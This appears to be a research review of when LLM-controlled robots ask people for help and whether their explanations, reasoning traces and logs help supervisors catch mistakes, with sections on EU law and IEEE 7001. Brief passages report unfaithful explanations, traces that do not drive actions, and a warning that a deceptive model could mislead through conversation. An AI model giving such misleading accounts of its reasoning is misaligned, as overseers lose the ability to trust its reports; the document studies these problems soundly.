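With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score sets the threshold. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For the request for water, the model might give 0.46 to the still water, 0.38 to the sparkling water and less than 0.10 to everything else. The robot would keep both waters and ask which one the person wants. If the person had said "still water", the model might have given that option 0.91, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

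If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the method keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts this rule with the usual uncalibrated confidence threshold.

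A worse language model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched their model to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E, the plans still met the target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 examples, the true figure would typically be about three percentage points higher or lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. Labelling the examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones. For multi-step tasks, each example's score depends on the step where the model assigned the lowest confidence to the right option, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

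### Results on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the instructions. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests such as throwing away an expired drink. The targets for correct plans were 75% and 85%, respectively. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with Simple Set, which the team tuned to plan as well as KnowNo. Simple Set adds options in order of score until their total passes a chosen level.

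| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

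Asking made the robots much more successful, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than Simple Set to get the same result. But KnowNo still asked in most trials. These rates are a poor guide to how often a robot would ask in an ordinary home, because the researchers made many of the requests ambiguous on purpose. In simulation, the help rate was 18% when the request used an unusual word, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 69% when it left out the exact position.

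### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the right option will be in the set, on average, in situations like those used for calibration. It doesn't guarantee that the robot can carry out that option. In the kitchen, the robot's skills worked about 86% of the time, so it planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of situation. If all the calibration examples involve drinks and snacks, the threshold may be wrong for a request to clear up broken glass. Even in familiar situations, the guarantee applies only to the average, so the errors can fall mostly on dangerous requests. A robot that gets 90 of 100 requests right meets a 90% target even if its ten mistakes include all five requests that involved a hot stove.

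Two further assumptions are that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person gives the right answer. If an object detector labels the vinegar as water, "pick up the water" may be the only option left, and the robot will bring vinegar without asking.

### A readable list of doubts

A person can learn much more from the surviving options than from a confidence score of 0.46, because the options show what the robot can't decide between. In the sorting test, for example, the options might be to put the peanut butter on the blue plate or on the green plate. Software can turn these into the question "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

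KnowNo's list of remaining options also determines whether the robot asks, whereas a driving model's reasoning trace may have no effect on where the car goes. If one of the two options on the list fell below the threshold, the robot would act instead of asking. The list is therefore a faithful account of why the robot stopped, although the scores remain unexplained, as they do in SayCan.

A person learns less when the robot doesn't ask a question. In one kitchen trial, the person said "Put the soda in the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. This happened to be what the person meant, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The person would have had no sign that the robot had made an assumption.

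### Fewer unnecessary questions

A user who wants fewer mistakes has to accept larger sets and more questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, define the help rate as the share of steps that require a person's input, and warn that it can become prohibitively high. They try to reduce it by training the language model to produce sets with only one option. When the right option is in the set, training adds a penalty based on

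max(0, p − δ)

where p is the highest score of any wrong option and δ is the threshold. The penalty falls to zero once every wrong option is below the threshold. When the right option is missing from the set, the penalty mostly disappears and training concentrates on getting the answer right. The team reports lower help rates than with ordinary training or an earlier method that also penalised large sets. The guarantee still applies because the software calibrates the threshold again after training.

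*Introspective Planning* (2024) gives the language model examples of reasoning about uncertainty, so that its uncertainty better matches how ambiguous the request is. A person can clarify an ambiguous request in a word or two, but asking about a clear one wastes their time.

### When no available action would work

A question can't help if the robot understands the request but lacks the skill to fulfil it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents UPS, which checks what the robot can do before deciding whether to ask. The robot's control network proposes ten sequences of movements, a learned simulator predicts how each would end, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. A language model then scores each distinct result and "none of the above", and conformal prediction selects a set of these options.

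If the set contains one result, the robot goes ahead. If it contains several, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on the corrections. A person can therefore tell whether the robot is unsure what they want or unable to do it. The guarantee depends on the predictions and descriptions being accurate.

With a real robot arm that could ask for help, a person had to intervene in 6% of steps when the robot put a cup in a bin and 5% when it inserted a table leg, counting each question as one step. When people instead watched the robot and took over whenever they saw fit, they intervened in 10% and 6% of steps. The second difference is small, but those people also had to watch the robot the whole time, which the rate doesn't include.

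### Help for vision-language-action models

KnowNo needs a short list of options, which a VLA doesn't produce. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) point out in *INSIGHT* that a VLA produces long sequences of movement tokens, and that its errors often build up gradually, for example as the gripper drifts away from an object. Their system measures how uncertain the VLA is about each token, and a small network uses the pattern of uncertainty to decide whether the robot should ask for help.

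When experts had labelled every step in the training data, INSIGHT requested help at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones. When the labels showed only whether each run had succeeded, these rates fell to 11% and 1%. The robot therefore interrupted less but was more likely to ask too late or not at all.

Karli and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, with a threshold meant to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. The threshold didn't limit unnecessary requests. In familiar conditions, the method caught 82% of the steps that needed help, as intended, but about two thirds of its requests were unnecessary.

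In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from complete runs of a task, so their guarantee covers failed movements as well as bad plans. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the VLA's next movement is from an expert's and asks for help if the difference exceeds the threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers test many candidates. Suppose the user accepts a 20% failure rate and the robot fails in 10 of 100 calibration runs with one candidate. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would do this well less than 1% of the time, which is good evidence that the candidate meets the target. The researchers apply a stricter test when there are more candidates, then pick the passing threshold that leads to the fewest requests for help.

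The table gives averages for three VLAs on simulated LIBERO tasks.

| VLA | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Decisions at which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The timing of the requests mattered. When π0-FAST requested help equally often but at random moments, it succeeded in only 65.5% of attempts. Even with well-timed requests, it failed in more than half of its attempts at the longest tasks, where it requested help at 66.3% of its decisions.

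The "expert" in these tests was another trained network, which supplied the next movement. Doing this for half of a robot's decisions would be very tiring for a person. INSIGHT and R2-VLA also reveal less than KnowNo, because they show that the VLA is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about. A person called to help would have to work that out from the scene.

### Asking another robot first

A robot in a team can also ask its partners for help. In VADER (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024), a language model plans the steps and a vision model answers questions about the camera image, such as whether a table is clear enough to wipe. If the answer is no and the robot can't fix the problem, it posts a request to an online service, where another robot or a person can accept it. VADER gives robots priority over people to preserve the autonomy of the whole system.

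In a pilot study, a robot with a wiping tool had to clean a table with a can on it. It asked a robot with a gripper to remove the can, then wiped the table. The pair completed the task in 6 of 11 trials. Four of the failures came from faulty hardware and one from a mistake about whether the table was clear. The researchers designed the task to require both robots, so the study doesn't show how often robots in a team would normally need each other.

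VADER asks for help when its vision model finds a problem. It doesn't use a calibrated threshold or guarantee success, but its request names the obstacle, so a person can check the request against what is on the table.

### The cost of being asked

Asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the question:

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

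If fetching the wrong drink wastes two minutes and a question takes 20 seconds of someone's time, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above about 17%. If the mistake would put a metal bowl in a microwave, the robot should ask even when its chance of being wrong is much lower. KnowNo's threshold doesn't account for this difference, because its error rate counts every mistake equally.

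Help rates don't measure the cost of asking very well either, since each study counts something different.

| System | What it counts | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, sorting food | Planning steps with a question | 58% |
| KnowNo, kitchen | Trials with a question | 67% |
| UPS, two real tasks | Steps with a person in control, plus one for each question | 5% to 6% |
| INSIGHT, expert labels | Steps flagged as needing help | 5% in successful runs, 47% in failed ones |
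| R2-VLA | Decisions passed to another network | 21% to 49% |

UPS seems to need far less help than KnowNo, but a question counts as only one movement step even if it interrupts someone's phone call. The share of trials with a question may matter more to a person than the share of steps. In the sorting task, KnowNo asked no question at 42% of its steps but still needed someone available in 92% of trials.

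Asking for help also takes time. In VADER's user study, 19 people each met a robot that asked them to move the chairs blocking its path and one that never asked. The robot that asked always finished its task but took over 15 minutes, more than 65% of which it spent waiting for the language model to respond. The other robot gave up after about 5 minutes. Faster models would shorten the wait for responses, but people would still need time to stop what they are doing and move the chairs.

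The participants didn't rate the robot that asked as significantly less trustworthy or less successful, but the study was small and could have missed a difference. The study also provides little evidence about interruptions, because the participants were there to watch the robot. In an office, VADER would ask the nearest person, even one in the middle of a conversation.

People who get too many requests may start to approve them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Others may turn the requests off, as many experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent did. None of these robot experiments tested for approval fatigue. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always answers correctly, R2-VLA used a network as the helper instead of a person, and VADER's participants met each version of the robot only once.

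KnowNo's results give an idea of how much worse a robot might plan if the person it asks always picked the first option. When several options could be acceptable, as in the sorting and kitchen tests, the robot lists them with the highest score first, so it would end up doing what it would have done without asking. Correct plans would fall from 87% to 62% in the kitchen test and from 76% to 41% in the sorting test, but the robot would interrupt the person just as often.

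## Do explanations and records help the people who supervise or investigate a robot?

Suppose a robot hands someone vinegar instead of water. Its owner wants to know why in time to prevent a repeat, and if the person drank some, an investigator may want to know weeks later. Both people depend on what the robot can explain or what it has saved. Raptis and colleagues found that earlier surveys of robots with language models proposed neither audit logs nor modules for explaining decisions. Researchers have since built several explanation generators, but few have tested whether these help people catch more mistakes.

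### Narrating what a robot does

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the language model that made the decision. Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026), in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, had a language model steer two robots in conversations with 66 students in 24 groups. At every turn, the model decided whether a robot should speak and wrote down why. The team sorted 610 of these explanations into themes and found that the explanations stressed agreement, participation and a smooth conversation. The analysis covers only what the model wrote, so it can't show whether the model gave its real reasons.

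RONAR relies on the robot's own data instead. In Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, it turns recordings from a household robot into a running commentary:

1. Software lines up the camera images, joint readings and planner status, which arrive at different rates.
2. It keeps a moment if the picture and the joints have changed enough since the last one it kept, or if the planner has moved to a new step.
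3. For each of these moments, it describes the nearby objects, the state of the robot's body and the progress of the plan in words.
4. A language model combines this description with the commentary so far and writes the next few sentences.

RONAR's users can choose to hear only warnings, a short summary, or every detail with numbers. In one recording, the robot's arm had caught on a chair outside the camera's view. Most people who watched the video thought the robot couldn't find the sink. RONAR's commentary mentioned that the arm was extended and warned of an obstruction.

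Keeping only some moments from a recording can leave out the important one. RONAR's usual setting kept about 30 of the roughly 1,018 moments in an average recording, and only 62% of failures had a kept moment within 1.5 seconds. If the moment when a robot drops a cup is left out, the commentary may still mention that the cup is gone, but not how the robot dropped it.

RONAR's test robot also followed a fixed sequence of steps, so the commentary could correctly report which step it was on. A VLA has no such sequence, so a narrator would have to guess from the movements what the robot was trying to do, and a sensible guess could be wrong.

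### Asking a behaviour tree "why?"

A behaviour tree allows a more exact answer because the robot follows it directly. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?" The system records the state of the tree and the robot's surroundings while the robot works. It then builds a causal model, a map of what affects what, from the tree's structure and a description of what each part reads and changes. It answers a question by looking for changes to the recorded situation that would have led to B.

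In one example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to memorise. When the person answers incorrectly, the robot ends the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The system explains that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the reason for a decision by describing what would have changed it.

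To check the explanations, the researchers changed one fact about a simulated person, such as how good the person's memory was, and found the first point at which the robot acted differently. They then asked why the robot had done so and checked whether the answer included the changed fact. They gave two language models the same tree, causal information and saved states.

| Source of the explanation | Found the changed fact | Runs that named a nonexistent variable | Average time |
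|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the causal model | 100% | none | 0.5 s |
| Phi-4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

The gap is large, but the test favours the search. The search returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and as many as 37. A language model limited to one reason could give a correct one and still fail because the test expected another. If any valid cause counts, DeepSeek-R1's single reasons were right 59% of the time. Both language models were small enough to run on one desktop computer, and the researchers acknowledge that a chain of specialised agents might do better.

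The perfect score also depends on an accurate causal model, because the search can't find explanations that rely on a connection the model omits. The search also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result. This is true of a simulator with fixed random numbers, but a physical robot may hold a wet bottle on one attempt and drop it on the next.

Asked why the robot brought vinegar, the system might answer that its detector had labelled the bottle "water". An investigator would then know to check the detector, but the tree, like any readable plan, doesn't show what happened inside a trained network.

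### Limiting a language model to recorded facts

A correct explanation can still be hard to read. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use logical rules to work out the facts and a language model only to word them. They store the facts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them.

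Their system compares runs of a job in which a person and a robot inspect the cases of computer drives. It records how long each run took, how many tasks it involved and how much human intervention it needed. For each measure, it finds the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of past runs. With ten past runs and a share of 80%, this is the narrowest range that contains eight of them. A run counts as typical only if all three measures are within their ranges.

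The language model then turns the comparison into a short explanation. Its versions were shorter and scored better for readability than the original text, and an automatic measure found their meaning similar. But the score on such a measure may barely change if "slower" becomes "faster", and nobody tested the explanations on people. The system can also report that a run was unusually slow without identifying the cause.

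### Do people diagnose failures better?

People seem to like explanations from language models, but not always. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 participants found a language model's explanations of simulated agents more helpful than ones built from a fixed template, and didn't prefer explanations written by people to the model's. But Love and colleagues cite a later study of robots with behaviour trees in which people found a language model's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than templates. Neither result shows which explanations helped people find a mistake.

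Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. Each of 24 participants watched four recordings of a robot failing to put a cup in a sink, using a different display for each: video only, video with all the sensor readings, selected images, or the full system with commentary. Every participant got a different pairing of recordings and displays, so an easy recording couldn't favour one display. For each recording, participants said when the failure happened, were told the correct time, and then explained the failure. Three robot experts judged the explanations.

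With RONAR's commentary, participants were about as accurate as with video alone but took much less time. Adding raw sensor readings to the video didn't make people more accurate, so a more complete record isn't necessarily more useful. The commentary's advantage may be smaller for other people and places, because the participants were mostly young and highly educated and all the recordings came from one robot in one home.

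According to the abstract, RONAR makes recovery from failures more efficient, but the participants only diagnosed recorded failures and never had to stop or correct a moving robot. RONAR was also slow because it called a language model repeatedly. The delay hardly matters in an investigation but could matter to someone who has to act in time to prevent a failure.

A supervisor also needs a way to act on the diagnosis. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) aimed its explanations at people who must help a robot recover, when most techniques were for experts. According to *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), many systems can explain a robot's mistaken belief but don't let a person correct it, and few let the person start the recovery. For example, if a robot says it has the water but is holding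 vinegar, its owner should be able to correct it and have it change its plan.

### When explanations make wrong answers convincing

An explanation can also make someone trust a mistake. More of the evidence for this comes from exam questions than from robots. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. The participants had finished secondary school, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned more for correct judgements. Each group had 25 people.

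| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw only an argument in favour accepted the most wrong answers, and those who saw both sides accepted the fewest, but the differences were small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the one-sided argument made roughly four more mistakes, and those who saw both sides made roughly seven fewer.

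In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces made people much more likely to accept right answers but made almost no difference to how often they accepted wrong ones. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Overall, traces did as well as the two-sided arguments. But a robot's supervisor is there mainly to catch mistakes, and the traces didn't help people do that.

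The effect was clearer when people found a trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but the share of answers they judged correctly was lower with helpful traces (55.8%) than with unhelpful ones (66.7%). The unhelpful traces came with more wrong answers, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

People were also poor at recognising which explanation came from the model's own work. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the actual trace in 56.5% of cases. An investigator who chose the explanation that seemed clearest could therefore choose one that played no part in the decision.

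*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people who trusted and agreed with a model more were less likely to notice mistakes in its reasoning. This is a correlation, so trust may make people careless, or people who miss a mistake may have no reason to lose trust.

Explanations can also help a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with advice from an AI. Those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for those who saw experts' explanations. The first group was also the best at rejecting wrong advice, but still followed it more than half the time.

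The results probably differ partly because people could check the explanations in one study but not in the other. Questions on a law-school test usually contain what a reader needs to judge an argument, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't verify. Someone in the kitchen could check "I took the water from the left shelf" against the bottle on the counter, but a remote supervisor with only the text would be more like the participants with the physics problems.

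Studies of robots often measure trust rather than understanding. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people decide whether to let a robot deliver medicine alone or to steer it themselves. After a failure, the robot explains itself briefly or at length, apologises and promises to do better, or denies the failure. Whether people then let it work alone is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, but a persuasive apology could lead someone to rely on a robot that will fail again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding. People guess a model's answer to a new question before and after they read its explanation. Researchers could adapt this test by asking people whether a robot would still take the left bottle if someone turned the label round, then turning the label to check their predictions.

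### Explanation through conversation

People rarely get everything they need from one explanation, so they ask further questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should help people understand them through this kind of back-and-forth. The approach is "agentic" because the model takes an active role in explaining. It would keep track of what a person knows or has misunderstood and use that to choose what to explain next. The person would gradually learn to predict what the model will do.

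A person might ask a robot "Why that bottle?" and then "Could you read the label?" An owner might need only a two-sentence answer, while an engineer might want the detector's scores. Kim and colleagues argue that without such help, people will fall behind as models become more capable. Their paper argues for a research programme and illustrates it with hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show that conversations work better than fixed explanations.

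They also warn that conversation may leave out important behaviour and that a deceptive model could use it to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, they consider methods that inspect the model's internals more suitable. A robot's explanation can also be wrong without any deception, because a model can sincerely describe a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it explained how it added two numbers.

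One of their ideas combines the two approaches. Researchers would change a model's internal activations while talking to it, and check whether its explanations matched the effects. If they suppressed the feature for "water" and the robot stopped reaching for the bottle but still said it was going to fetch water, they would know not to rely on its account.

Conversations are hard to use as evidence because the questions affect the answers. Two investigators could interview the same robot and get different explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. This would preserve the model's answers, but the investigator would still need a record from the time of the accident to check them against.

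### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles concern records and understanding:

- Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output. The instructions must describe its limits and how to collect and interpret its logs.
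- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, a robot's AI counts as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or if it is used in a listed area such as employment or policing. A model that stops a robot arm when a person comes near might qualify, while one that only chooses which bottle to fetch might not.

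The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed areas and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the current legal text rather than the 2024 version for the dates and the treatment of machinery.

The EU Machinery Regulation is more specific about robots. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the older Machinery Directive still governs new machines. Under the regulation, manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, have the machine tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. Such machines must also record data about the decisions of their safety software and keep it for a year. This record is meant to let a manufacturer prove to the authorities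 that the machine meets the rules, so an injured owner may not get to see it. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a VLA whose weights are fixed once it leaves the factory.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, measures transparency on separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, because these groups need different things. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 requires interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask why the robot just did something, and at level 4, a user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts to the user. A robot that talks fluently but saves no records could score well for users and badly for investigators.

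### Would a saved reasoning trace be enough?

A saved trace would help with several of these demands but wouldn't meet them alone.

| Demand | What a saved trace offers | What else the robot or its maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, automatic logs | The steps the model wrote, with times | Sensor data, movements, faults and human interventions |
| AI Act, output that users can interpret | A readable next step | Instructions that state how reliable the trace is |
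| AI Act, human oversight | Something to read, if it appears in time | A way to override and stop the robot |
| Machinery Regulation, what the robot will do and why | A plan and a reason in words | Evidence that the movement follows them |
| Machinery Regulation, record of safety decisions | Little, if separate software makes them | That software's inputs and decisions |
| IEEE 7001, "Why did you do that?" | The reason the model wrote | A test of whether it was the real reason |
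| IEEE 7001, "What would you do if…?" | Nothing about situations that didn't occur | A simulation or a search like Love and colleagues' |

The AI Act's rule on logs covers events, and writing a trace is an event. A company could therefore log every trace accurately even if the text had no influence on the robot's movement, which is what experiments with edited traces found for some models. The log would correctly show that the robot wrote "pick up the water" before it picked up the vinegar. An investigator who assumed that the text caused the movement might blame the model's plan when the fault was in the movement.

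The trace becomes much more useful if the robot also saves the instruction, the camera images, the model's exact version, settings and random numbers, and the movements the model produced. An investigator could then test the trace by editing it and seeing whether the planned movement changed.

This takes far more storage than text, and images from a home raise privacy problems. A robot could keep the full record for a few minutes and save it permanently only after a collision, a human intervention or a complaint. But if on Monday the robot put the vinegar where the water usually goes, and on Friday it served the vinegar, the images that explain the mistake would have been deleted.
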